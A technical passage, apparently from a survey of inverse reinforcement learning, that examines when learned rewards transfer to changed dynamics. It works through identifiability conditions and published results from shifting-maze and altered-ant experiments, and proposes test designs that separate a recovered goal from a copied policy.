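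Cao and colleagues did not give a practical way to check for such coincidences. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a rank calculation. They write the formula for all fitting rewards in each environment and set the two formulas equal, because the reward is the same in both. Each state-action pair then gives one linear equation, whose unknowns are the two value functions. The matrix of this system has the blocks I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side for each action. A constant can always be added to the reward, so one degree of freedom always remains, and the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. With 16 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 64 equations for 32 unknowns, and the matrix needs rank 31.

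If the two environments differ only in the discount factor, the requirement is the same as the exact condition for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert. In either case, the experimenter has to know the transition probabilities and the experts' full policies.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A bonus for rainy days affects all actions equally, so no choice reveals it. Missing the bonus does no harm if the weather is still beyond the agent's control in the target environment, but it matters if the change gives the agent some influence over a variable that the experts could only observe.

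Real demonstrations are finite, so a learner knows each expert's policy only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that satisfying the rank condition can then be useless. They add a second environment to their two-state example by shifting the transition probability of one action in one state by a small amount β. The rank is high enough for any β above zero. But under the reward with the wrong sign, the second expert is suboptimal only by an amount that shrinks with β, and a finite set of demonstrations may not reveal so small an error.

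They replace the yes-or-no condition with angles. For given dynamics, the shapings that the expert's behaviour can't reveal form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Two environments have two such subspaces, and principal angles measure how far apart they lie, as an ordinary angle does for two lines. The first principal angle is always zero, because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues holds, and its size indicates how much error the learner can afford. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

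ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

under any dynamics, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the prediction in a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. One expert demonstrated with a north wind and the other with an east wind of the same strength. Stronger wind gave a larger second angle, a learned reward closer to the true one, and better performance in two new environments, one with a south wind and one without wind but with the actions shifted round. Villin and colleagues later used principal angles to construct environments for one of their transfer experiments.

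With only one source environment, the guarantee is local. The loss in the target is small if the largest principal angle between source and target is small, which is always the case when their dynamics are close. This makes a test hard to design, because a change mild enough for the guarantee to hold may also be too mild to make the copied policy fail. To extend the guarantee to severe changes, the experimenter has to restrict the form of the reward or collect demonstrations under a second set of dynamics. That second environment can't then serve as the test, because a copying method would also have been trained on its demonstrations.

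These results assume soft-optimal experts and a positive lower limit on how often any policy visits each state. The constants are also very large. With the usual entropy bonus, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. An experimenter could use the angles to compare candidate environments, but the bound is far too loose to predict a score.

### How an error in the reward reaches the target

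Even if the conditions for recovery hold, the learned reward used to train the new policy will contain some error. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of using offline data from the source and target environments. The usual method estimates the reward in the source, holds it fixed and then solves the target problem, so an error in the source estimate shifts the target values roughly in proportion to its size. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, which removes this proportional effect. Sampling error in the transition data remains under both methods. They confirmed the comparison in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

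The standard test holds the learned reward fixed during re-optimisation, so it uses the first method. A moderate shortfall from the oracle may therefore come from too few demonstrations rather than from a reward that favours the old actions. Repeating the test with more demonstrations would help distinguish these causes, since a shortfall from sampling error should shrink.

Hao and colleagues assume a soft-optimal source expert and choose among the many rewards that fit by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. Suppose this policy goes left at the fork and takes the only available action elsewhere. Fixing its reward at −1 per step before the goal recovers the true reward for both routes. Fixing it at 0 gives the advantage reward, and the agent stays at the wall. Both normalisations fit the demonstrations equally well, so the experimenter needs outside knowledge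 of the task to choose between them.

Their error bounds also require coverage, which for the joint method means that the source data must include the states and actions that the best target policy will use. An expert that always goes left supplies no data on the route on the right, which is the only way to the goal once the wall is up.

### What to check before choosing the change

The designer of a test wrote the true reward, so they know whether it depends only on the state. If it also penalizes actions, such as the torque a robot applies, a state-only learner can't represent it and may fall short of the oracle for that reason alone. The designer can remove the penalty from the true reward for the experiment, or collect demonstrations in two environments and let the learned reward depend on the action. If nobody knows the expert's reward, the designer can use the theory of Cao and colleagues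 to check whether a state-only reward could explain the demonstrations. Such a reward can explain a soft-optimal policy only if a single value function accounts for the relative frequencies of all actions in all states. With 16 states and 4 actions, this condition gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, so most policies would fail the check.

The designer should also list every state the agent can reach after the change, not just those on the oracle's route, because a wrongly high reward in any of them can attract the new policy. Removing a wall may open a room the expert could never enter. Closing a route may force the agent through cells the expert could have visited but never did. A wall can also let the agent stay in a place the expert always had to leave, as at the fork, so a record of visited states isn't enough. In a small environment, the designer can work out which rewards fit the source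 behaviour and whether any of them leads to a different policy in the target. If one does, a failure after re-optimisation doesn't prove that the method copied the expert, because the demonstrations provided no basis for choosing the true reward over that one.

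## Which changes to maze walls separate the two?

Moving a wall is one of the simplest changes in dynamics. The agent's body stays the same, and its actions have the same effects everywhere except beside the wall. Several groups have made this change in the same small maze, which Fu and colleagues designed to test AIRL.

### The shifting maze

In Fu and colleagues' shifting maze, the agent moves a dot (a point mass) across a flat surface towards a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall is on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target environment.

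Fu and colleagues learned four rewards in the source maze, two with AIRL and two with GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. For each method, one reward depended only on the state and the other on both state and action. They re-optimised a policy on each reward in the target maze and averaged the scores over five runs.

Only the state-only AIRL reward brought the agent to the goal consistently. The action-dependent AIRL reward led it back along the old, blocked path. The frozen GAIL policy scored −29.9. GAN-GCL scored lower, at −40.2 with the action-dependent reward and −41.8 with the state-only one. Fu and colleagues say that GAN-GCL learns poor rewards even for the original task, so its failure in the target is weak evidence about transfer, though it does show that making a reward state-only isn't enough.

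AIRL may have benefited from using a linear function for its reward term, while GAN-GCL used a neural network with two layers of 32 units. If the inputs were the agent's coordinates, a linear reward could increase steadily across the maze but couldn't be higher along a winding path than on both sides of it, so it could encode little of the old route.

### What a maze score says about reaching the goal

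All published scores for this maze are negative, even those of policies trained on the true reward, so the agent receives penalties on its way. Suppose the penalty at each step equals the agent's distance from the goal. An agent that stops at the wall then accumulates penalties until the run ends, while one that reaches the goal accumulates them only on the way there. In the repetitions described below, oracles scored between about −5 and −8, and frozen copies scored −32 and −36.

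Scores in between are harder to interpret. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) repeated the maze with five trials per method. The oracle scored −4.98, state-only AIRL −8.07 and action-dependent AIRL −19.28. The five action-dependent policies probably all did about equally badly, because the standard deviation of their scores was only 2.03. If two had reached the goal and scored −5 while three got stuck and scored −30, the average would have been similar but the standard deviation would have been at least 12. The policies may have reached the goal in some episodes, or stopped nearer to it than a copied policy would. The average can't distinguish these cases, so an experimenter should also report the share of runs that reach the goal.

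*oIRL* (2020) uses grid mazes with a different scoring rule that makes arrival easier to see. The agent gets nothing until it reaches the goal, and then 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps taken and n_max is the limit, so any positive score in a single run means that the agent arrived. In one task, the agent learns to cross a row of lava through a gap in the middle, and the gap then moves to the right-hand end. However, *oIRL* describes transferring the policy directly, so success would show that the policy is robust rather than that the reward is correct.

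### Repetitions with other methods

Qureshi and colleagues' own method adds a term for empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. The method learns a reward that depends on the action, yet it scored −7.01, slightly better than state-only AIRL. They didn't run a frozen copy of the old policy, so their results show which rewards transferred but not how badly that policy would have failed.

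Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, did include frozen copies, from the imitation methods DAC and OPOLO. They compared these with AIRL, f-IRL and their own method, OPIRL. The f-IRL method matches the distribution of states the expert visits. OPIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator but reuses stored experience so that it needs less interaction with the environment. They ran 20 episodes for each of five random seeds.

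| Method | Carried into the target maze | Mean score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | Frozen policy | −32.1 | 2.9 |
| OPOLO | Frozen policy | −36.0 | 0.5 |
| AIRL | Learned reward | −44.4 | 12.0 |
| f-IRL | Learned reward | −120.0 | 31.0 |
| OPIRL | Learned reward | −14.4 | 1.2 |
| Oracle | True reward | −8.4 | 2.2 |

OPIRL closed about three quarters of the gap between the copies and the oracle. AIRL failed here, although it had solved the maze in studies by Fu and colleagues and by Qureshi and colleagues. Hoshino and colleagues attribute the failures of the other IRL methods partly to too little interaction with the source environment. The ranking of the methods also differs between studies. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL beat OPIRL in the same kind of maze when they trained AIRL's source policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement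 learning algorithm. They trained for 4 million steps before treating the reward as learned.

### When a learned reward does worse than a copy

Two of the learned rewards in Hoshino and colleagues' table, from AIRL and f-IRL, scored below both frozen copies. The AIRL reward's mean is only 8 to 12 points lower and its spread across seeds is 12, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. The f-IRL reward scored at least 84 points lower, nearly three times its spread.

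f-IRL's score of −120 points to a fault other than copying the expert. A reward that encodes the expert's policy would reproduce that policy in the target maze, and the agent would score about as badly as a frozen copy, around −30 to −36. A frozen copy usually gets no further than the old passage, whereas a re-optimised policy goes wherever the learned reward is highest and stays there, even if that is a far corner.

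Adversarial training could produce such a reward. The discriminator learns to give low values to whatever the learner does and the expert doesn't. Early in training, the learner wanders into the half of the maze that the expert never uses, so the reward may become low there. After the wall moves, the only path to the goal goes through that half.

Fu and colleagues also note that, as training goes on, the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy on that reward. To reduce this problem, they kept samples from the previous 20 iterations in the discriminator's training data.

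A score below the copied policy's shows that the reward is unusable in the target maze, but not that the method learned a policy. The agent's final position is more informative. If the agent ends up pressed against the wall where the old passage was, the reward is probably for the old actions. If it settles elsewhere, the reward probably peaks in the wrong place. If it never settles, the training may have failed.

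### Four edits to one room

To compare wall changes, suppose a grid is seven cells wide and five deep, with the start in the middle of the bottom row and the goal in the middle of the top row. A wall fills the middle row except for a gap at its left end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a run ends at the goal or after 50 steps. The expert reaches the goal in 10 steps by going left along the bottom row, up through the gap and right along the top row.

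| Edit | Frozen copy's cost | Best possible cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap moves to the right end | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A second gap opens in the middle | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| A new wall appears in the bottom right corner | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The gap closes and no other opens | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Moving the gap to the right end closes the route used before, as in the shifting maze. The new room mirrors the old one, so the task is equally hard and all the return the copied policy loses is regret. The published maze is nearly as symmetric. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020), policies trained on the true reward averaged −7.37 in the left maze and −7.33 in the right one, over ten seeds.

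This edit changes very little of the dynamics. The two rooms share 28 cells with four actions each, which makes 112 combinations of cell and action. Only the four moves into the old and new gaps, from above and below, now lead to a different cell. That may help explain why the action-dependent rewards of Qureshi and colleagues transferred well. Success in a mirrored maze is therefore weak evidence that a reward would still work after a change that alters the effect of every action.

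A new gap in the middle gives the agent a shortcut. The copy still reaches the goal, so the success rate doesn't change. With a 50-step limit, the copy would score 0.82 under the scoring rule of *oIRL*, and the best policy would score 0.93. The experimenter has to look at the route or the number of steps to tell the two apart.

The shortcut can also expose a faulty reward that passes the mirrored test. Suppose a learned reward gives a penalty of 0.3 for each step from a cell on the old path and 1 for each step from any other cell. It explains the demonstrations because the old path still has the lowest total penalty. When the gap moves to the right, the total penalty is 9.3 for going round and 15 for waiting on the old path for 50 steps, so the re-optimised agent goes round and matches the oracle. When the middle gap opens instead, the total penalty is 3.0 for the old path and 3.3 for the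 shortcut, so the agent keeps to the old path and takes 10 steps instead of 4. Closing the used route hides this error because it removes the path that the reward favours.

A new wall in the bottom right corner is off the expert's route, so it serves as a control. A copied policy that receives only its own coordinates will behave exactly as before. If the policy works from a camera image, its score may fall because the image has changed, even though the best route is the same. A similar fall after the gap moves would then be partly due to the changed image.

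A fixed penalty per step gives zero regret when every gap is closed, as it did when walls closed both routes at the fork. If the penalty for each step is instead the straight-line distance to the goal, an agent with the right reward waits directly below the goal, three cells away, while the copy waits at the old gap, about 4.2 cells away. Regret is then positive even though the task is unsolvable, so an experimenter who uses a distance-based score should check that the oracle reaches the goal before calling the task feasible.

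### Lacking the goal, or lost in an unfamiliar place

The new route through the mirrored room has eleven cells, and only two of them, the start and the goal, appear in the demonstrations. A policy trained by imitation has no expert action to follow in the other nine. If a random movement or a slide along the wall carries the agent into the right-hand half, the demonstrations don't determine the policy's action there.

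A frozen copy can therefore fail in two ways. It may go to the old gap and push against the new wall, because the expert went that way, or it may leave the old path and get lost. Getting lost doesn't show that the copy lacks the goal, since a policy could be aimed at the goal and still act badly in places where it never trained. The re-optimised policy avoids this problem because it trains in the target maze.

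An experimenter can separate the two causes by leaving both gaps open in the source room and starting the expert from every cell of the bottom row. The expert takes the nearer gap each time, so the demonstrations cover both routes. The experimenter then closes only the left gap in the target room.

The experimenter then runs the copied policy from both sides. From the fifth cell of the bottom row, it should still go through the right gap and arrive in 9 steps, which shows that it can handle that half of the room. From the third cell, the expert went left and took 9 steps, but with the left gap closed, the best route goes right and takes 11. A policy re-optimised on a correct reward should take that route. If the copy instead goes left and stays at the closed gap, unfamiliar cells can't be the reason, because the demonstrations included every cell on the way to the right gap and beyond it.

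This version also makes a failure of the learned reward easier to interpret. In the original maze, the expert never visits the right-hand side, so the demonstrations may not determine the reward there. In this version, the demonstrations include the whole route. But the test is easier for an IRL method, which no longer has to infer from one route that another would also be good.

Arnob's experiments suggest that reaching the unfamiliar half is a large part of the difficulty. His off-policy version of AIRL solved the shifting maze, but its scores varied widely across seeds. He had continued training the old policy instead of starting a new one, and he notes that such a policy explores little. He then let an expert policy act for up to 100 steps and handed control to the learner at a random moment. Performance improved and varied less. These starting points can reveal part of the correct route,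 so a comparison of rewards should give them to every re-optimised policy, including the oracle.

He also tried a policy made of several small networks and a gating function that sets how much each one contributes. Retraining only the gating function in the target maze didn't work, apparently because new combinations of the old movements weren't enough. The agent learned the new route only when he retrained the small networks as well.

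### Two or more barriers

If a room has one wall with a gap at its left or right end, an agent that picks an end at random gets past in half of its runs. With three such walls in a row and no second try at any of them, the agent gets through in only one run out of eight, so a success is much less likely to be luck.

With several walls, the experimenter can also change one and leave the others alone. If only the second of two gaps moves, the copied policy should pass the first wall and stop at the second. Passing the first wall shows that the policy still works in the target environment. The experimenter can also record how many walls each agent passes, which gives more detail than recording only success or failure.

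Zhang and colleagues added two more complicated mazes, PointMaze-Double and PointMaze-Multi, to the original pair. In one experiment, they learned a reward in the single-wall maze and re-optimised a policy in PointMaze-Multi. In another, they learned the reward in PointMaze-Double instead. They used five seeds and included a frozen BC policy, a random policy and an oracle. They kept the same pairs of mazes in their later paper on random matrices.

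The best combination was learning the reward with PPO in the source maze and training the new policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) in the target. It came close to the oracle in all the maze experiments, and in PointMaze-Multi it made little difference which source maze the reward came from. The two results can be compared directly because the target, and so the best attainable score, is the same. The expert's path differs between the two sources, so a reward tied to that path would probably have done better from one than from the other.

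Training the new policy is also more difficult in the harder mazes. When Zhang and colleagues re-optimised the PPO-learned reward with PPO instead of SAC, the result was among the best in the single-wall maze, but they report no such success in PointMaze-Multi. The PPO and SAC versions used rewards learned in the same way, so the difference between them probably comes from how well each algorithm explores. The oracle used SAC, so it doesn't show whether PPO could have solved the maze on the true reward.

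## Which changes to the robot's body separate the two?

Moving a wall affects a robot's motion in a few places, but changing the robot's body affects it almost everywhere, because the same torque at the same joint now moves the robot differently. The usual test robot is the ant, which has two motors in each of its four legs. Researchers have disabled its legs, shortened them and doubled their length, and these changes test different things.

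### The ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues trained an expert to make an ordinary ant run forwards, meaning in a fixed direction across the floor, whichever way the ant's body faces. The expert ran in that direction with its body sideways.

The researchers then disabled and shrank the two front legs. The stumps stayed on the body, so the ant still had as many joint readings and motor commands as before. The old policy could therefore run unchanged, and the learned reward could take the new ant's states as input. Removing the legs altogether would have reduced the number of readings and commands, and the researchers would have had to adapt the policy and the reward before testing them.

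Qureshi and colleagues point out that in their version of the task, an ant with only its hind legs working can't run sideways. It has to turn before it can crawl. Turning alone brings no forward progress, and the expert controlling the ordinary ant had no reason to do it. A policy trained afresh on AIRL's state-only reward learned to face the direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs.

Other groups found different gaits. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a disabled ant that crawled using its two stumps as supports, and the ant of Hoshino and colleagues turned round and moved backwards. Since several new gaits work, an experimenter should measure forward progress rather than similarity to the oracle's gait.

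In Fu and colleagues' test with a disabled ant, the oracle scored 315.5 and the frozen copy scored −58.8. Re-optimising AIRL's state-only reward gave an average of 130.3 over five runs. The action-dependent reward gave −41.4, and the two GAN-GCL rewards gave −44.8 and −43.4. Only the oracle and the ant trained on the state-only AIRL reward moved forward.

The failures are hard to tell apart by score. Rewards for locomotion usually include a penalty for large torques, so an ant that moves its legs without getting anywhere ends up somewhat below zero, whichever reward it was trained on. Either a reward for the old sideways gait or a meaningless reward could produce such a score. The action-dependent AIRL reward was 17 points better than the frozen copy, but that doesn't show it had captured any more of the goal.

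In a maze, the agent's final position helps explain a failure. With the ant, the experimenter can record which way the body faces and compare the torques that the re-optimised policy and the frozen copy apply in the same states. If the torques match and the ant never turns, the learned reward probably encodes the old gait.

### How much of the gap a reward closes

Raw ant scores from different studies can't go on one scale. On the ordinary ant, the expert scored 1537.9 for Fu and colleagues, 935.1 for Qureshi and colleagues and 4875.1 for Hoshino and colleagues, probably because the studies differ in their training and their versions of the simulator. Within one study, the frozen copy and the oracle provide a scale:

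share of the gap closed = (re-optimised score − frozen copy's score) / (oracle's score − frozen copy's score)

A share of 0% means the learned reward did no better than the copied policy, and 100% means it did as well as the true reward. Fu and colleagues built the disabled ant in the table. Hoshino and colleagues made the other two ants by shortening the front legs of one and doubling the length of all four legs of the other.

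| Altered ant | Learned reward | Re-optimised score | Frozen copy | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front legs disabled | AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | −58.8 | 315.5 | 51% |
| Front legs disabled | AIRL, action-dependent | −41.4 | −58.8 | 315.5 | 5% |
| Front legs shortened | OPIRL | 621.9 | −39.4 | 729.9 | 86% |
| Front legs shortened | f-IRL | 463.1 | −39.4 | 729.9 | 65% |
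| Front legs shortened | AIRL | −9.1 | −39.4 | 729.9 | 4% |
| All legs doubled | OPIRL | 2024.1 | −4.1 | 5419.4 | 37% |
| All legs doubled | f-IRL | 554.4 | −4.1 | 5419.4 | 10% |
| All legs doubled | AIRL | −42.8 | −4.1 | 5419.4 | −1% |

Hoshino and colleagues ran two frozen copies, one from DAC and one from OPOLO, and the table uses the DAC copy because it scored better. The OPOLO copy scored −47.2 with shortened front legs and −23.5 with doubled legs. Using it instead would change each share by at most about one percentage point. AIRL's low shares are weak evidence about transfer because it had already failed on the ordinary ant in this study.

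OPIRL's raw score with shortened legs is almost five times AIRL's on the disabled ant, but the shares are much closer, at 86% and 51%. Even the shares are only roughly comparable, because one group disabled the front legs as well as shrinking them and the two groups trained their policies with different algorithms.

Ni and colleagues repeated the disabled-ant test with the code of Fu and colleagues and 32 demonstrations. f-IRL scored 141.1, and maximum-entropy IRL, an older method that looks for the reward under which the recorded runs are most likely, scored 145.5. They didn't run a frozen copy. They list GAIL's score as −29.9, which is the score Fu and colleagues reported for the maze. The score for the ant is −58.8. With the correct figure, f-IRL closes 53% of the gap between GAIL and the oracle and maximum-entropy IRL closes 55%, close to AIRL's 51%. These shares are approximate because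 the oracle's score also matches the one in the earlier study, which used a different training algorithm.

An appendix lists a higher f-IRL score of 232.5 (which would be 78%), but this is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, shown beside the other methods' scores from the main comparison. It doesn't show that f-IRL is usually better or that extra demonstrations caused the improvement. The averages are more useful because both methods used a neural network for the reward and neither used AIRL's special discriminator. Partial transfer to the disabled ant therefore doesn't depend on AIRL's discriminator or its linear reward.

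### Two rewards that imitate equally well

Qureshi and colleagues also disabled the front legs, again without running a frozen copy, so the table gives their results as a percentage of the best score on each body.

| Method | Ordinary ant, % of expert | Disabled ant, % of oracle |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | 29% | 41% |
| AIRL, action-dependent | 69% | 11% |
| Their method, action-dependent with empowerment | 69% | 81% |

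The second and third methods imitated the expert equally well on the ordinary ant. After the change, the reward from one led to a score of 46.1 and the reward from the other to 348.4, while an oracle scored 432.7. The standard deviations over five trials were 14 and 43, far smaller than the difference. Both rewards could depend on the action, so this dependence doesn't by itself prevent transfer.

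The missing frozen copy matters most for the score of 46.1, which might be what the old policy would have earned or might reflect a little real progress. The score of 348.4 is easier to interpret, because this body can't do the old sideways run and a policy can hardly come so close to the oracle without a new gait.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the modest score of the state-only reward to the torque penalty in the true reward, which a state-only reward can't represent. They observed that the ant moved violently and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. The low score on the ordinary ant fits this explanation, since a missing penalty would lower the score there too.

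Training a second oracle on the disabled ant, using the true reward without the torque penalty, could test this explanation. It would be scored on the full reward, like the other policies. If it also flipped over and scored about 175, as the ant trained on the state-only AIRL reward did, the missing penalty would account for the shortfall. If it scored close to 433, the learned reward would have to be wrong in some other way.

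### Shorter legs and longer legs

Hoshino and colleagues' frozen copied policies performed close to the expert on the ordinary ant but failed on both altered ants. The two changes left different amounts of reward achievable. With shortened front legs, the oracle earned only 15% of what the expert had earned on the ordinary ant, but with doubled legs it earned slightly more than the expert.

Shortening the front legs and doubling the leg length also differ in which gait works afterwards. Retrained on OPIRL's reward, the ant with short front legs had to turn, but the long-legged ant moved in the same manner as the ordinary one. Shortening the front legs therefore rules out both the old torques and the old style of running, while doubling the leg length rules out only the torques. A learner that had memorised the old style and could practise on the long-legged body would do well there, just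 as an agent with reversed arrow keys can relearn its old path.

Suppose a learned reward gives the ant its forward speed at each step, plus 1 whenever its body faces the way it did in the demonstrations. If the expert never turned, this reward fits the demonstrations. If the ordinary ant runs sideways at a speed of 3, it earns 4 per step. A long-legged ant that runs sideways at 3.3 earns 4.3, so the re-optimised policy runs properly and the error in the reward stays hidden. An ant with short front legs has to turn to move. It can turn and crawl at 0.5 for a reward of 0.5, or stay still, facing the original way, for a reward of 1. The re-optimised policy stays still and scores no better than the frozen copy.

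The reward in this example depends only on the state and includes part of the right goal. It would pass the test with longer legs and fail the one with shorter legs, so the test with shorter legs is better for detecting a reward tied to the old posture.

Longer legs give a finer measure of how good a reward is because the attainable score is much higher. An ant that earned 600 points would close 83% of the gap with short front legs but only 11% with long legs. f-IRL showed a similar pattern, scoring 463.1 with short front legs and 554.4 with long legs, which closed 65% and 10% of the gap. If the true reward was the same for both bodies, the two ants made roughly the same progress, and the percentages differ mostly because the oracle scored much higher with long legs.

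f-IRL was capable of producing a faster run, since it had scored 3230.3 on the ordinary ant from a single demonstration. Its low score with long legs therefore suggests that the change of body did some damage, although Hoshino and colleagues also trained the rewards for transfer for only half as many steps as the policies in their ordinary benchmark.

OPIRL averaged 2024.1 on the long-legged ant with a spread of 1434.5, compared with a spread of only 5.0 on the ant with shortened front legs. If these spreads are standard deviations over the five random seeds, at least one seed on the long-legged ant must have scored above 2,600 and at least one below 1,400, so the average may not describe a typical reward. When the spread is this large, an experimenter should report each seed separately and train several policies on each learned reward. If policies trained on the same reward differ widely,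 the training is unstable. If they agree but differ from one reward to another, the method has recovered a good reward in some seeds and not in others.

### States the reward network has never seen

A new body also changes the reward network's inputs. The network learned from states visited by the ordinary ant and by the policies that tried to imitate it in the source environment. Outside that range, the network is extrapolating and its output may be wrong, even if it gave sensible values for every state in the source environment.

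The long-legged ant cannot keep both its familiar joint angles and its familiar torso height. If a leg is a straight rod of length L that slopes down from the torso at an angle θ, the torso stands at a height of L × sin θ. Doubling the leg's length while keeping its angle at 30 degrees doubles the torso's height. To keep the torso at its old height, the leg has to flatten to about 14.5 degrees.

Doubling a leg's length also doubles the speed of its foot when the joint turns at its old rate, so the torso may move at speeds that never occurred in training.

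Adversarial training could produce a reward that penalizes unfamiliar torso heights, much as it could lower the reward in the unused half of the maze. If the learner often rears up and falls over early in training on the ordinary ant, states with a high torso may end up with a low reward. A long-legged ant has a high torso when it stands normally, so a policy trained on this reward might crouch instead of running, and fail without having copied any of the expert's actions.

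A limit on the reward can also cause trouble. Ni and colleagues keep the output of their reward network between −10 and 10. If ordinary running already reached the upper limit, a body that could run faster would earn nothing extra for it.

These failures would lower the share of the gap that a reward closes, as copying would, so the score alone wouldn't distinguish them. To narrow down the cause, the experimenter can record the oracle and the frozen copy on the new body and compute the learned reward for each run. If the copy's run gets the higher total, the reward is wrong on this body. If the oracle's run does, the reward at least ranks these two correctly, and the re-optimised policy may have failed because training did not find a good gait.

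When the copy's run has the higher total, the next step is to look for the inputs responsible. For example, the experimenter can replace the torso height in both recordings with its usual value from the source environment and recompute the totals. If the oracle's run now has the higher total, this suggests that the unfamiliar height caused the error. It is only a hint, because the altered states may be physically impossible, but the test requires no further training.

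The choice of change can also reduce the problem. Fu and colleagues both shrank and disabled the legs, which altered the geometry and the forces. Disabling the motors but keeping the legs at full length would make the sideways run impossible or much worse, while leaving familiar heights and joint angles within reach. Comparing that ant with one that has short, working legs would show how much of a reward's loss comes from the new geometry.

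### Rewards over abstract states

Another approach is to learn a reward from features that change little between bodies. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, learn a reward from demonstrations by two ants, each with a different pair of legs disabled, and test it on an ant with a third pair disabled. A reward based on the full state is hard to transfer because the leg readings differ from ant to ant. Gui and Doshi argue that the torso readings stay mostly the same, so a reward based on the torso should work whichever legs are disabled.

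The paper's method, TraIRL, learns a compressed description of the state, called an abstract state, so no one has to pick out the torso by hand. It learns this description in the following steps.

1. One encoder network, shared by both source ants, turns each state into an abstract state z.
2. Each ant has its own decoder network, which tries to rebuild the original state from z. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises abstract states that stray from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information z can carry.
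3. A discriminator compares the abstract states that the experts visit with those that the learner visits. It estimates the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the least average distance by which one set would have to move to match the other.
4. The method adjusts a reward defined on z so that a policy trained on it brings this distance down.
5. In the third environment, a new policy trains on the finished reward.

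Gui and Doshi report that rewards learned from two versions of a task trained the right behaviour in a third. They tested this on standard simulated robots and on a set of tasks in which a robot assists a person.

Forward speed may stay comparable across all these ants, but the torso's heading can change. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, disabling the front legs made the ant turn its body, and disabling a different pair could require yet another heading. A reward that also depended on heading could therefore fail in the same way as the posture reward above. The two source ants help if their headings differ, because a reward tied to one heading would then fit only one set of demonstrations.

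The encoder can also receive unfamiliar inputs, since it takes the whole state, including the legs. The choice of source ants affects how serious this is. If one has its front legs disabled and the other its hind legs, the demonstrations include every leg both working and disabled, so a target ant with both left legs disabled is a new combination of familiar conditions. If both source ants have the same leg disabled, that leg never works in any demonstration, and a target ant that uses it produces readings that appear in no expert's run.

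Training for accurate reconstruction also makes it harder to remove leg information from z. A decoder can learn that certain legs on its own ant never push, but it can't reproduce the changing angles of the working legs unless z contains something about them. How much leg information z retains therefore depends on the balance between the two training terms. An experimenter can check for this information by training a small network to predict the joint angles from z. If the network succeeds, the reward could still depend on the old gait.

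When the abstract reward is learned from two source ants, the frozen copy must also learn from both sets of demonstrations. A policy trained on both might cope with a third disabled pair of legs without any goal, for instance by adjusting to whichever legs respond. If it did, the new ant would be too mild a change to show that the abstract reward was right.

Ni and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on f-IRL's reward for the ordinary ant and reached 82% of the expert's return, so Gui and Doshi go too far when they write that rewards from AIRL and f-IRL can't be used this way. f-IRL also closed most of the gap on the ant with shortened front legs. The long-legged ant, where f-IRL closed only 10% of the gap, better supports the case for abstract states. A reward based almost entirely on forward speed might do much better there, which could be tested against the same frozen copies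 and oracle.

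## How strong must a change in gravity or friction be?

Gravity, friction, mass and motor strength can change by any amount, whereas a wall either blocks a route or leaves it open. A change can be too small to affect the old policy, or so large that no policy can do the task. The experimenter has to find a strength between these extremes, which doesn't exist for some robots.

### What each change does to a controller

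A joint's acceleration is the motor torque, minus the torques from gravity and friction, divided by the inertia of the parts it moves. Doubling gravity doubles the gravity torque but not the inertia, while doubling every mass in the robot doubles both, as well as the maximum friction force under its feet. With doubled masses, the robot moves as it would with its old masses and half the motor torque, except for the effects of resistance inside the joints. Testing a robot with a heavier body is therefore nearly the same as testing it with weaker motors.

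Feedback compensates for small changes in gravity or friction. Suppose a copied policy holds a robot arm level, which takes 10 newton-metres of torque in the source environment. The policy always supplies this torque, adds 100 newton-metres for each radian the arm is below level, and subtracts 100 for each radian it is above. If gravity is multiplied by k, the arm settles 10(k − 1)/100 radians below level. The policy succeeds if the arm stays within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of level, and the motor can supply at most 21 newton-metres.

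| Gravity, relative to the source | Torque needed | Copy's error | Error with twice the feedback | Can any policy hold the arm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.075 (fails) | 0.038 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.050 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 1.75 | 17.5 | 0.075 (fails) | 0.038 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | 0.100 (fails) | 0.050 | Yes |
| 2.25 | 22.5 | Arm drops | Arm drops | No |

The copy fails once gravity exceeds 1.6 times its old value, and the motor fails at 2.1 times. Only increases between these two values can distinguish the copy from a policy retrained on the right reward. Reducing gravity to below 0.4 times its old value also works, and the motor is never the limit there.

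A copy with twice the feedback passes at every strength of gravity at which the task is possible, so no change in gravity can expose it as a copy. A policy with memory could do even better by adding up past errors until the sag disappears. The result also depends on how the task is scored. If the score falls steadily as the error grows, instead of counting only success or failure, the first copy loses a little at every new strength.

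### Where a gait stops working

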